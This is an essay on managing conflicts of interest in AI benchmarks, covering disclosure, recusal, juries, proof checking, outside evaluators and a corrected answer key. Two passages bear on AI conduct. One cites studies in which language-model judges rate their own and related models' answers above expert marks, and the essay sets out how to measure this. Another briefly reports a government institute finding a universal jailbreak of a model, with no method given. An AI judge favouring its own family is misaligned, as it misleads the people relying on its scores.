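Reviewers from adjacent fields can handle many decisions. A physicist can check whether a chemistry answer follows from its stated assumptions, though perhaps not whether the assumptions are realistic. The organiser should also ask these reviewers about their ties to developers. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, note that the FDA has paid less attention to conflicts among the patient and consumer representatives on its committees than among the scientists. Some of those representatives are active in groups that drug companies fund. A reviewer from outside AI could similarly work for an institute that depends on a developer's grants.

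*Blinding* removes the names of the systems from the answers, as in OpenAI's GDPval. It takes little work and lets people with weak ties mark answers, because they can't favour a system they don't recognise. But some will recognise a system by its style. The organiser can check by asking markers to guess which system wrote each answer. With five systems, random guesses would be right about 20 per cent of the time, so a rate of 50 per cent would mean the blinding had largely failed. Blinding also doesn't work for decisions about rules, since everyone can tell which companies would benefit from a higher limit on computing power.

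*Paired reviewers* have opposing ties, one to developer A and the other to developer B. They mark the same answers separately, and a third expert with no ties decides when they disagree. If they agree on 80 of 100 disputed answers, the third expert has only 20 to judge. The method works best on answers from A and B, because both reviewers may be glad to see a third company's answer fail. Both may also prefer lenient marking that makes every system look good.

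*Cooling-off periods* cover jobs taken after a decision. Panel members could agree not to work for a ranked developer for six months after their last ruling, so that the developer can't immediately reward them with a job. A looser rule, which would make panel members easier to recruit, would let them take the job but require the organiser to announce it and have someone else recheck their closest rulings in that developer's favour.

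### Friends and shared beliefs

These rules mostly concern money and employment, but evaluators can also favour people they like or agree with. Bak-Coleman's earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), traces links among the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve members. For instance, one of METR's board members was a founding adviser to Transluce, and the head of Guidelight, another member, used to be a policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI. Bak-Coleman adds that many of the groups grew with money from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much of the work on AI safety.

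*Key Institutional Considerations* makes a similar argument. It says the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with developers' staff, and quotes another analysis that found "much cultural or social entanglement" between the two groups. It warns that people with the same training and views on AI risk could form a "monoculture" and miss the same problems. Its authors also have a stake in this argument, since they work for organisations that evaluate AI or promote evaluation, and they want a wider range of evaluators.

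Neither source measures whether these links change evaluators' findings, and the direction of any bias isn't obvious. Friendship with a developer's staff would probably make an evaluator more lenient. A shared belief that AI is dangerous could make the evaluator harsher, or more interested in rare catastrophes than in everyday errors. Such a belief does little harm to a ranking if it affects every system equally, but it matters if it favours one company's approach, for example if the panel gives extra credit for cautious answers and one developer trains its models to be cautious.

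Recusal works for close personal ties. A panel member should withdraw from a dispute that involves a partner, a close friend or a former student, and the organiser can ask about these relationships as it asks about shares. Recusal works poorly for shared beliefs, because they affect every decision and a ban on them could leave no one eligible. *Ensuring Committee Integrity*, a chapter on the FDA's committees, similarly separates "intellectual bias" from financial conflicts. *Key Institutional Considerations* argues that neutral evaluators can have opinions, as long as these don't decide the findings in advance.

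The better remedies for shared beliefs are to include people with different training and to write the marking criteria before anyone sees the answers. The organiser can also test for favouritism directly by having two groups of reviewers mark the same 100 answers, with the company names swapped for one group. If answers tend to get higher marks under one company's name, the reviewers are favouring that company, whether because of money, friendship or belief.

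## Disclosing ties to contributors, competitors and readers

An organiser can recuse someone only after learning about that person's ties. People outside the benchmark can use the same information to decide whether to help with it, compete in it or believe its scores. Disclosing a tie is easy but doesn't remove it, and experiments suggest that disclosure can make the advice of those who disclose more biased.

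### Three audiences

Before deciding whether to help, contributors need to know who is paying, who will own the problems they write and whether a developer may use those problems to improve its models, because they can't take a problem back once a developer has seen it. Many contributors to FrontierMath learned about OpenAI's role too late to consider it in that decision.

The organiser should also send contributors the terms in writing and let them decline without giving a reason. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, describe experiments in which people felt pressure to follow an adviser who had just admitted a conflict, because refusing would look like distrust. The pressure eased when they could refuse quietly. Contributors may feel the same pressure when a colleague asks for help.

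Before they enter, competitors need to know who wrote the rules and who has seen the tasks, so that they can ask for the same access as a rival or stay out. A company that learns this after the results can complain, but it is too late to do either.

Readers need the disclosure beside the score, because journalists and companies copy scores without the paper that explains them. A general list of clients is less useful. Epoch AI's published list includes a 2026 project with OpenAI to audit FrontierMath's data, but someone looking at a FrontierMath score would have to know the list exists, and Epoch may leave out contracts worth less than $30,000.

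### What the statement should contain

| Subject | Details to give | Who needs them first |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Name, amount and whether payment depends on a score | Contributors |
| Owner | Who can share, license or withdraw the tasks | Contributors |
| Access | Which company saw which questions and answers, and on what date | Competitors |
| Designers' ties | Employers, shares, and recent or possible jobs with developers | Competitors |
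| Models | Exact versions that helped write, check or filter the tasks | Competitors |
| Publication | Who may see, delay or edit the results beforehand | Readers |

A designer who has no ties to report on a subject should write "none". Otherwise, readers can't tell whether there was no tie or nobody asked.

### Rules in other fields

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which writes technical standards, asks participants to name both their employer and whoever supports their participation. Under IEEE SA's *Disclosures of Affiliation*, a consultant typically lists her own firm as her employer and her client as her affiliation. The minutes of each meeting include both. People who don't disclose their affiliations lose their voting rights until they do, and a false declaration can lead to penalties for both the participant and their employer. The *Registration List*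 from a meeting of IEEE 802.16, a wireless standards group, has a footnote for attendees who received no credit because their declaration was invalid.

Benchmark designers could ask question writers to list both their affiliation and their employer. An engineer who works for a developer but writes questions in her free time could then truthfully list herself as independent, and readers would still see her employer.

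*Intellectual Property Rights in IETF Technology* (Bradner and Contreras, 2017) requires IETF participants to disclose any patent they know of that may cover a technology under discussion, if they, their employer or their sponsor own it or profit from it. They must do so as soon as reasonably possible, give the patent's number if it has one, and name the document it affects. A general warning that patents may exist doesn't count. The rule also covers patents that someone in the participant's job would reasonably be expected to know about, so employers can't avoid it by keeping staff ignorant.

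Anyone who can't disclose a patent, for example because an employer forbids it, must stay out of the work it affects. This rule is the one most worth copying. Under it, a benchmark designer whose contract barred them from naming the sponsor would have to renegotiate the contract or turn down the project.

Many medical journals use a form from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) on which authors disclose ties to any organisation, commercial or not, whose interests the paper may affect. Authors list all support for the work itself, however old, and other ties from the past 36 months. ACNR's *Author Disclosure* gives the example of someone writing about how common high blood pressure is, who should declare ties to every maker of drugs for it, even if the article mentions no drugs. By the same reasoning, a benchmark designer should declare ties to developers whose systems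 the benchmark leaves out. However, authors fill in the form after the work is done, which is too late to inform contributors.

NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, has renamed its track for benchmark papers "Evaluations & Datasets" (NeurIPS, 2026). An FAQ from April refers authors in this track to the main conference's general policies (NeurIPS, 2026). Policies written for all research papers are unlikely to require disclosure of who saw a benchmark's hidden tasks, so designers should publish this even if a conference doesn't require it.

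### A vendor that ranks other companies' systems

*IBIB* (Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan, 2026), Iterate.ai's benchmark of business systems, discloses in a long and frank statement that Iterate.ai paid for all the testing, which cost $245.99, and that the vendors of the eleven ranked systems had no notice and no chance to reply before publication.

Iterate.ai admits that leaving out its own products is "not a remedy" for bias. It built the benchmark to test its own systems internally before release, so the tasks may reflect what those systems are designed to do.

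The paper includes results under alternative scoring rules, so readers can check how much the rules matter. The main ranking counts failed responses against a system, which puts OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna fifth. It would be first if only valid responses counted. The last-place system gave 23 answers that contained the required data, correctly formatted, but surrounded it with ordinary prose. Stenstrom and colleagues treated these as format failures but concede that more lenient software could have recovered most of them.

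Readers can't check the 128 tasks or the answer key, which are secret. They also can't see how Iterate.ai's own systems scored, so they can't measure any advantage those systems have on the company's benchmark. The authors don't identify which of the ranked systems are competitors' products or mention whether they own shares in any of the developers. They use digital fingerprints to reveal later changes to the tasks, but readers can't use these to judge whether the original choice of tasks was fair.

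About 30 per cent of the tasks were a reserve for checking whether the benchmark had become too easy. An Iterate.ai employee controlled the reserve, and the company used all of it for this ranking, so no unseen tasks remain for a later check.

The authors also disclose that they used OpenAI's tools to help review code, extract evidence and edit the paper. An OpenAI model ranked first, 0.97 points ahead of an Anthropic model. Nothing suggests that the tools affected the result, but without the disclosure, readers would not know to ask whether they had. The full disclosure statement gives readers good reasons for caution but no way to correct the scores. Having an outsider inspect a random sample of the tasks and answers would reassure readers more than further disclosure could.

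### Advisers who exaggerated more after disclosing

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested disclosure with jars of coins. Cain's dissertation of the same name gives the details. The participants were 147 students, each either an adviser or an estimator. Advisers examined six jars closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, received an adviser's written suggestion and guessed the jar's value.

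Estimators always earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate, while others earned more when the estimator guessed too high. In one of the two groups with this conflict of interest, estimators saw a note disclosing it in large type under the adviser's suggestion.

| Average | No conflict | Undisclosed conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
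| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's pay per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure raised the average suggestion by $4. Estimators trusted the suggestions less, but the gap between the suggestions and their guesses grew by only about $2.50, which could be due to chance. Their average error rose by 30 per cent.

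The researchers propose two explanations. Advisers may feel free to exaggerate once they have warned the other person, or they may exaggerate to make up for the distrust they expect.

One weakness of the experiment is that students tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice sometimes moved them closer to the truth. The jars held $18.16 on average, almost exactly the average guess after disclosure, although individual guesses were often far off. A follow-up with 261 people used house prices, which participants estimated more accurately, and kept the same pairs together for four rounds. The houses had sold for an average of about $190,000. Advisers with a conflict of interest suggested $236,137 when the conflict was undisclosed and $255,394 when they had to disclose it.

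Knowing about a bias also doesn't make it easy to correct. In another experiment in Cain's dissertation, 112 students estimated quantities such as the population of the United States after seeing a suggested figure that was 50 per cent too high or too low. Warning them that someone had chosen the figure to push their estimates up or down made no significant difference. Readers may have the same trouble ignoring a benchmark score that they know a competitor paid for.

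### Advisers who could refuse the conflict

Advisers in the coin-jar experiment couldn't avoid the conflict of interest, but Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, found that disclosure can help when advisers have that choice. Their advisers knew how many dots in a large grid were filled in, and advised people who could see only a small corner of it. When the advisers couldn't avoid the conflict, disclosure again made their advice worse, raising the average exaggeration from 29 dots to 92.

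The researchers then let advisers choose between pay that rewarded accuracy and pay that rewarded high guesses, which created a conflict of interest. Without disclosure, 63 per cent chose the conflict. That fell to 33 per cent when advisers knew they would have to disclose it, and the average exaggeration fell from 62 dots to 8. In a third experiment, 39 per cent accepted the conflict without disclosure, compared with 16 per cent when disclosure was compulsory and 23 per cent when it was voluntary. Voluntary disclosure probably worked because people learned when their adviser had chosen not to disclose.

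Other studies found that disclosure reduced bias when advisers could build a reputation, when clients could punish bad advice, or when professional norms were strong. Cain and Banker object that these experiments made dishonesty unrealistically easy to spot. In one, a client could ask for a penalty, and the system automatically punished the adviser if the advice had been bad. Outside the laboratory, a biased adviser can usually claim, and may believe, that the bad advice was an honest mistake.

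This objection is persuasive, but Cain is partly defending earlier work. The two authors declared no conflicts of interest, which shows that a standard declaration can miss a researcher's attachment to a finding. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, also found that mandatory disclosure can make advice worse, and suggested it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

### When disclosure is enough

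None of these experiments involved benchmarks, and a designer who hopes to publish again has more to lose than a student advising a stranger. But the experiments suggest that disclosure works best when someone can act on it. Organisers should therefore announce the disclosure rules before anyone accepts money or a role, while people can still refuse a tie they would be embarrassed to disclose.

Disclosure alone is enough for contributors who can decline to contribute and for competitors who can stay out of the benchmark. It can also be enough for readers if the tasks are public and a program marks the answers, because anyone can repeat the test or recalculate the scores, leaving out the sponsor's tasks.

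If the tasks are secret or the marking takes judgement, disclosure mostly records the problem without fixing it. A reader who learns that a competitor saw the questions early can't tell how much, if at all, this raised its score. The organiser then needs to remove the tie, have the person with the conflict recuse themselves, or have an outsider check the result.

Where possible, the organiser should publish a corrected score along with the warning, since readers are bad at making the correction themselves.

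### A model statement

A university might publish this note beside the scores for an imaginary benchmark of 300 chemistry problems:

> Company A paid for this benchmark and wrote 12 of its 300 problems. Removing those 12 lowers the score of Company A's model from 61.7 to 61.1 per cent and raises the score of Company B's model from 61.3 to 61.8 per cent.

The note would link to a full statement:

> Company A paid the university a fixed fee of $300,000. The university owns all the problems. Company A submitted its 12 problems and their answers on 2 March 2026. No ranked company saw the other 288 problems before testing on 14 September, when the university sent all 300 questions, without answers, to each company's servers. One of the five designers worked for Company B until November 2025 and did not choose problems or mark answers. No designer owns shares in a ranked company or is discussing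 a job with one. The designers discarded 400 of 700 candidate problems because two openly released models both solved them. Neither model is in the ranking or closely related to one that is. The appendix lists the exact versions. Company A saw the results a week before publication and could point out factual errors, but it had no right to delay or edit the results. The university told contributors about Company A's payment and access before they agreed to write problems, and it sent the text before this sentence to every competitor a month before testing.

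## Scoring, auditing and settling disputes

A benchmark designer's ties to developers matter less when readers don't have to trust whoever marks the answers. The most trustworthy scores come from tests that require each system to supply evidence a simple program can check.

### Proofs that a program can check

When a SAT solver finds a solution, it prints the value of each variable, and anyone can put the values into the formula to check them. A claim that no solution exists is harder to check, because even 100 true-or-false variables have about 10³⁰ possible combinations. For these claims, the SAT Competition's main track therefore requires a proof, which is a list of small deductions ending in a contradiction. A separate program checks every step, so the result doesn't depend on whether an organiser favours the solver.

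Entrants choose the checker for their own proofs. The organisers should accept only checkers that outsiders have examined, since a faulty one could pass a bad proof. The other tracks don't require proofs, so a claim in those tracks that a formula has no solution has weaker support.

One wrong answer or certificate disqualifies a solver from every award, and the organisers mark it as disqualified on the results page. Teams can't withdraw after the deadline for final versions. The Model Checking Contest lets teams withdraw a tool at any time and then removes it completely from the record. The ban on late withdrawal suits AI benchmarks better, because a company that could withdraw after seeing its score would publish only its good scores.

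Some AI benchmarks also use machine-checked proofs. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes the 68 unsolved problems that Epoch released in Lean. Each model gets one attempt and a budget of $300 per problem (Epoch AI, 2026). GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3 per cent), and no human had to mark its proofs.

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement matches the original question. In October 2026, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems, 42 per cent of them with a complete Lean certificate. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer noted in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the originals. A benchmark designer can reduce this risk by publishing the statements before any system attempts them, so that developers can't pick an easier version. Someone with no tie to a developer should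 also check the formal translations, since Google prepared many of those in Epoch's benchmark.

### Letting the entrants settle the answer

The Model Checking Contest often has no answer key, because nobody knows the right answers in advance. Its organisers instead work out "trusted values" from the entrants' own answers. They first list every value on which a majority of tools, and at least three, agree. Each tool then gets a confidence rating:

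confidence = agreed values that the tool also found ÷ all agreed values

For each question, the organisers add up the confidence of the tools that gave each answer, and the answer with a weighted majority becomes the trusted value. If only two tools answer and they disagree, the organisers use the answer from the tool with the higher confidence. If only one tool answers, they accept its answer only if its confidence is at least 0.997.

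Suppose five tools compete and the first step produces 1,000 agreed values. For one question, three tools answered 15 and the other two answered 12, and the agreed value is 15.

| Tool | Agreed values found | Confidence | Answer to the disputed question |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 990 | 0.99 | 12 |
| B | 980 | 0.98 | 12 |
| C | 620 | 0.62 | 15 |
| D | 600 | 0.60 | 15 |
| E | 580 | 0.58 | 15 |

In the weighted count, 12 scores 1.97 and 15 scores 1.80, so 12 becomes the trusted value even though most of the tools answered 15. This is sensible if C, D and E are often wrong. But the formula, read literally, also counts unanswered questions against a tool, so these three tools may be accurate but skip hard questions.

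The method fails when tools share an error. Suppose instead that C, D and E use the same faulty code and give the same wrong answers to 100 of 1,000 questions. All five tools answer the rest correctly. Because C, D and E form a majority, their wrong answers count as agreed values. Each of them gets a confidence of 1.00, while A and B, which answered every question correctly, get 0.90. The wrong answers then win by 3.00 to 1.80.

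The organisers could count tools with shared code as one vote, and use another method to work out a sample of the disputed answers. An AI benchmark that uses the majority answer of several models as its answer key needs similar checks, because models trained on similar data can make the same mistakes.

Penalties make a faulty key more damaging. In the Model Checking Contest, a wrong value loses twice as many points as a right one earns, so if each question was worth one point, A and B would lose 200 points on questions that should have earned them 100. The penalty is meant to discourage guessing, which raises a tool's expected score only if the tool is more than two-thirds sure. The Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP) is much harsher. Under its *Call for Participation*, a tool earns two points for correctly reporting that a program meets its specification and loses 32 if it is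 wrong. A correctly reported violation earns one point, and a false alarm loses 16. In both cases, guessing raises the expected score only if the tool is more than 16/17, or 94 per cent, sure. With penalties this large, entrants need a good way to challenge the key.

### Rivals on the jury

SV-COMP lets teams compare the results with their own expectations and raise any inconsistencies with the chair. A jury of the chairs and one member for each team helps resolve disputes. According to SV-COMP's *Program Committee / Competition Jury* (2025), each competing jury member also reviews three or four submissions to check that the software and its accompanying paper meet the requirements.

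This arrangement needs no neutral experts. Rivals know where to look for mistakes and have a reason to report them. But they may agree to overlook one another's mistakes, or object to a correct result because it hurts them.

An institution can hold several seats even when each team gets only one. The 2026 jury has two chairs and 45 other members, who represent 60 tools and validators. Six of the 45 members and one of the chairs work at LMU Munich, and another six members work at the University of Freiburg. One LMU member represents five entries. If an AI benchmark copied this jury, a company could gain seats by entering more models. The organiser should therefore give each company and its subsidiaries a single shared vote, and no vote on disputes about their own results.

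In SV-COMP, each tool also produces a *witness*, a file that supports its answer. The answer usually earns points only if at least one *validator*, a separate program, confirms the witness, though the rules exempt some categories. Researchers at LMU represent both the verifier CPAchecker and a validator of the same name, so the only confirmation could come from the verifier's own team. Requiring confirmation from another team's validator would make the evidence more independent, but it might leave some categories with no usable validator.

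### Objections and audits in industry

The consortia whose members write the rules for computer benchmarks also have those members check the results. In MLPerf, the review takes place between submission and publication, a period of roughly five weeks:

1. Every company submits its results and code by the same deadline.
2. The submitters can then inspect one another's work, and each must review at least one other submission.
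3. A company that finds a violation files a written objection by a set date. It cites the lines of code and the rule they break.
4. A review committee settles the objection by consensus or a vote.
5. The submitter fixes the problem or withdraws the result.

Requiring objectors to cite a specific rule and specific lines of code makes it harder to object just to delay a rival. A company can still see its competitors' results before deciding whether to publish or withdraw its own, which is the main weakness of the process.

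A committee of SPEC members reviews processor test results, usually in about two weeks, before they appear on SPEC's website. The TPC instead requires a TPC-certified auditor to approve results on its main database benchmarks before publication. Members then have 60 days to challenge them. The company being tested hires and pays the auditor, but rivals can expose a lenient audit during those 60 days.

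Peer review can miss violations that don't show in the submitted files. In February 2024, SPEC marked more than 2,600 published results as non-compliant because of Intel's compiler, the software that turns source code into a runnable program. The compiler contained an optimisation that relied on advance knowledge of one of the test programs. Many of the results came from other companies that had used the compiler. An organiser therefore needs the power to invalidate results after the objection period, and should leave them visible with an explanation, as SPEC did.

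AI benchmarks can easily adopt written objections, but inspection is harder to adopt because an AI developer won't show rivals its model the way a chip maker can show them its test code. Rivals could instead inspect the prompts, settings and answers after testing. If the questions must stay secret, an auditor with no tie to a developer would have to inspect this material for them.

### How Olympiad markers agree on a score

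Human experts have to mark written proofs that no program can check, and they don't always settle on a single score. *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) gives the best model's result on ten research-level problems as "six or seven".

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students, has a detailed procedure for reaching a single score. Each country's *leader* argues for its contestants, and *coordinators* supplied by the host keep the marking consistent. The International Mathematical Olympiad's *Regulations* (2025) set out these steps:

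1. Before the contest, the jury, which consists of all the leaders and a chair, approves a marking scheme for each problem.
2. Afterwards, the leader and deputy mark their own team's solutions, and coordinators mark them separately.
3. Two coordinators meet the leader and deputy to agree on a whole number from 0 to 7 for each solution.
4. If they can't agree, the dispute goes to the *problem captain*, who is responsible for that problem, and then to the chief coordinator.
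5. If the leader still disagrees, the chief coordinator recommends a score to the jury, which decides by a simple majority of those voting.

The host country's contestants need different markers, because the coordinators would otherwise be judging their own country. For each problem, the leader and deputy of the country that proposed it mark the host's answers, with help from the problem captain. They may want the host's team to do badly, but they know the problem well and mark only that one.

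An AI benchmark could give developers the role of an Olympiad team leader. A company's representative would explain an unusual answer to two markers, but could rely only on what the model had written. A panel with no financial stake, rather than a jury of developers, should make the final decision. The 2026 Olympiad had 666 contestants and at most six per country, so there were at least 111 teams, and few had much to gain from one disputed mark. On a jury of five AI developers, four might gain from rejecting the fifth's answer.

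The full procedure also takes a lot of work. At six problems each, 666 contestants can produce 3,996 solutions. A benchmark that asked five systems for 40 proofs each would have only 200, and two markers could agree on most of them without a meeting.

### Marking the AI entries

Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reported scoring 35 of 42 points on the 2025 Olympiad problems (Chen, 2026, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*), but they used different markers. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said in a statement quoted by Willison that IMO coordinators and experts had officially graded and certified its results. OpenAI, although a competitor, chose its own markers. They were three well-qualified former Olympiad medallists, who marked each proof independently and then agreed on a score.

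The official grading also had weaknesses. In *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, a coordinator from that year wrote that no formal agreement or rules governed the AI entries. Representatives of unnamed companies walked around the closing party with laptops and asked coordinators to mark solutions on the spot. Marking at a party leaves out the consultation with colleagues and problem captains that keeps scores consistent.

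The scores may still be right despite these faults. Both companies published their solutions, and a commenter on the coordinator's post who read three of the problems expected both companies' answers to get full marks. Outsiders can use the published solutions to check the marking, but not to find out how many other attempts a company made or whether its prompts contained hints.

The terms were clearer in 2026. AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reports that companies received the problems only after the students had sat the exam, and that the companies had to submit their answers within a time limit. Xiaohongshu (RedNote) said that the test also prohibited human intervention, and that the company sent its solutions to the IMO's organisers for grading. Xiaohongshu and Huawei both announced perfect scores.

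The companies still announced their own results, so one with a poor score might have stayed silent. Students can't hide a poor score, because the Olympiad publishes even their zeros. Organisers should require every company to agree before the exam that they may publish its score. They should also keep official results separate from private tests. An investor, Deedy Das, reported that four other AI models also scored 42 when he gave them the problems himself, but AFP's article doesn't mention who marked the answers.

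### When a competitor's model is the judge

A language model can mark thousands of written answers cheaply. But many of the best models for marking come from developers in the ranking, and these models may give higher marks to their own answers or those of related models.

In *Play Favorites*, a 2025 paper, Spiliopoulou and colleagues compared nine AI judges with human experts on more than 5,000 answers. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated their own answers higher than the experts' judgements could explain. Both models also favoured other models from their own families, which matters more for benchmarks because a developer rarely enters the exact model that acts as judge.

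Some self-preference is justified, since a strong model's own answers may be better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, also from 2025, separated justified self-preference from bias by using mathematics, factual and programming questions with known answers. Much of the strong models' self-preference was justified. But when their own answers were wrong, stronger models were more biased towards them than weaker models were. Reasoning at length before the verdict reduced this bias. Newer models may behave differently, so an organiser should test the judge it plans to use.

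The organiser can do this by having experts mark a sample of answers without knowing which system wrote them:

self-preference = (judge's average − experts' average for its developer's system) − (judge's average − experts' average for rival systems)

Suppose the judge gives its developer's system 8.1 out of 10 and the experts give it 7.4. For the rivals, the averages are 7.6 and 7.3. The judge scores the rivals 0.3 points higher than the experts do, but it scores its developer's system 0.7 points higher, an extra 0.4 points. If the leading systems are 0.2 points apart, that could decide the ranking.

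A judge model from a developer outside the ranking is safer, as long as it isn't closely related to a ranked model. If every good judge belongs to a competitor, the organiser can use several and publish each one's scores. A judge excluded only from scoring its own developer's answers could still mark down rivals. Different systems would also be scored by different sets of judges, so a strict judge could lower some scores but not others.

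### Suspending an entrant

In the case of ImageNet, a contest in recognising objects in photographs, a small field punished a large company. Entrants could test their systems on the contest's server no more than twice a week, to stop them from tuning to the hidden answers. In June 2015, the organisers announced that a team from the Chinese company Baidu had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015, a period in which the limit allowed about 48.

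Baidu had reported an error rate of 4.58 per cent, slightly lower than Google's 4.82. The organisers asked the team not to use the server or enter the contest for 12 months. Baidu apologised and later dismissed the team's leader.

The organisers could act because the limit was clear and the server kept records. They didn't need to prove how much the extra attempts had helped, which would have been difficult. Losing a year of official results also hurt a company that wanted to advertise them. A penalty like this works less well if the company sponsors the benchmark, because the organiser would be suspending its own source of income. The rules should therefore set the penalty in advance and leave the decision to people who don't manage the sponsor's money.

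### Correcting FrontierMath

Organisers also have to correct their own mistakes. Epoch AI originally estimated that about 7 per cent of FrontierMath's problems contained errors, according to its article *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*. On 11 May 2026, it announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch then had people review the whole set, and published a second version on 12 June. It corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, which together make up 42 per cent of the set.

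| Set | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |

*The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that model rankings stayed "similar" after the benchmark was corrected, while every model's scores rose. The faulty problems had apparently lowered scores because correct answers were marked wrong or the questions had no clear answer. Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5 led the corrected benchmark with 87 per cent on Tiers 1–3 and 88 per cent on Tier 4.

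Errors that barely change a ranking can still mislead readers about what AI can do. Epoch had earlier estimated that existing models could solve at most 70 per cent of Tiers 1–3, even with repeated attempts. Some of that limit probably came from errors in the problems.

It took more than 18 months to find most of the errors, partly because few people could see the problems. OpenAI had most of the solutions, but its rivals had only samples, so they could not challenge the answer key the way SV-COMP's entrants can. Epoch's 2026 project with OpenAI to audit the data suggests that OpenAI, itself a competitor, helped pay for the correction. Outside mathematicians could reassure OpenAI's rivals by checking a random sample of the changes.

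Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records a smaller correction, made in January 2026, that followed a useful procedure. One Tier 4 problem had a faulty grading program, so Epoch regraded the models' saved answers. Another had a faulty question, so Epoch gave the corrected version to every model that had scored above 10 per cent on Tier 4. GPT-5.2 Pro got both right, which raised its score on the 48 private problems by about four percentage points. All the models that gained came from OpenAI, the benchmark's sponsor. Because Epoch published the reason for each change and the models affected, readers can see that it didn't simply raise a sponsor's score.

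According to the same page, Gemini 3 Pro solved nine of the 48 problems (19 per cent), but Epoch counted three others as wrong after repeated attempts to reach Google's servers had failed. Solving all three would have raised the model's score to 25 per cent. The organiser should decide before testing how to treat such technical failures, since a choice made afterwards could favour one company.

Problems with wrong answers in the key are also useful for detecting leaks. A model that works out an answer for itself is unlikely to reproduce an arbitrary mistake. Before discarding an old key, the custodian should check whether any developer's model gave the key's wrong answers unusually often.

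## Handing the test to an outside evaluator

An organiser who can't keep competitors out of the design and marking can hand the test to a body that builds no competing system and so has no entry of its own to favour. But that body may still depend on developers for access, money or permission to publish, and someone still has to write the tasks.

### NIST's tests of face recognition and search

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested other people's software for decades. In its face recognition tests, NIST's staff choose the tasks and the measures of accuracy. Any company or university in the world can enter for free. Entrants send in compiled software, which NIST runs on its computers, so entrants never receive the secret photographs. In the test of whether two photographs show the same person, each entrant can submit only once every four months.

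An AI benchmark could copy all of this for open-weight models. This is harder with closed models, because their developers rarely hand over a copy and the tester usually has to send the questions to the developers' servers.

Entrants have more influence in TREC, a yearly test of search software that NIST has run since 1992:

1. Volunteers from universities and companies propose a type of search task and coordinate the work on it.
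2. Entrants run their systems on the same documents and questions, and send NIST ranked lists of results.
3. NIST merges the top results from these lists into one pool and removes duplicates.
4. Assessors whom NIST hires judge whether each document in the pool is relevant, without knowing which system found it.

The volunteers who coordinate parts of TREC can have a stake in the outcome. In 2019, Microsoft researchers helped coordinate a part that used questions from Bing, the company's search engine. A government host therefore doesn't guarantee that designers and developers are separate, although NIST's control of the marking limits how much a coordinator can favor an employer.

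TREC also forbids entrants to base advertising claims on their results. In Esposito and Zhang's terms, this lowers the reward for influencing the test. AI developers might refuse to enter under such a rule, since publicity is much of what they gain from a benchmark.

### The British and American AI institutes

Two government bodies test the most advanced AI models, often before release. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the British technology department, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST. Neither sells a model, but both rely on developers for access.

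Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) gives an example of the limits of outside testing. AISI's experts needed six hours to find a "universal jailbreak", a technique for getting around the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI replied that it had fixed the problem and that other outside testers had confirmed the fix. AISI could not properly test the final version, and OpenAI had no duty to wait until it could. Although AISI had no reason to flatter OpenAI, the public still had to take the company's word on the version it released.

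The conflict-of-interest rules for CAISI's staff are stricter than most that private evaluators publish. A US criminal statute, section 208 of title 18, bars federal employees, including CAISI's, from working on a matter that would directly affect their finances. The ban also applies if the matter would affect the finances of a spouse, a minor child or any organisation with which the employee is negotiating for a job. AEF-1's employment question does not cover such job negotiations.

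An agency can waive the statute for an interest so small that it is unlikely to affect the employee's work, and regulations exempt holdings of up to $15,000 in publicly traded companies. An employee with $10,000 of shares in Google's parent company could test Google's model, but an employee with the same amount in a private AI company would need a waiver. Under a separate ethics rule, employees ordinarily stay out of matters involving a former employer for a year if a reasonable person would doubt their impartiality.

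British rules leave more to managers. The Civil Service Management Code requires staff to declare any shares or business interests, their own or their immediate family's, that they could use their position to further. The department can then tell them to sell those holdings.

Either set of rules would suit a benchmark's markers. The American one is easier for outsiders to check, because it specifies amounts and periods.

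### Governments have stakes of their own

Rules on employees' shares can't remove the government's own interest in the result. The US government wants American developers to lead and is also their customer. In September 2025, CAISI reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek lagged behind American ones on public and private benchmarks. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, used the announcement to warn against relying on foreign AI.

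That finding was probably right. According to Transformer, DeepSeek itself said in 2026 that its newer V4 model was three to six months behind the best models. But CAISI had helped to build some of the private benchmarks, so a reader in China had the same reason to be suspicious as anyone who sees a company's model win on the company's own benchmark.

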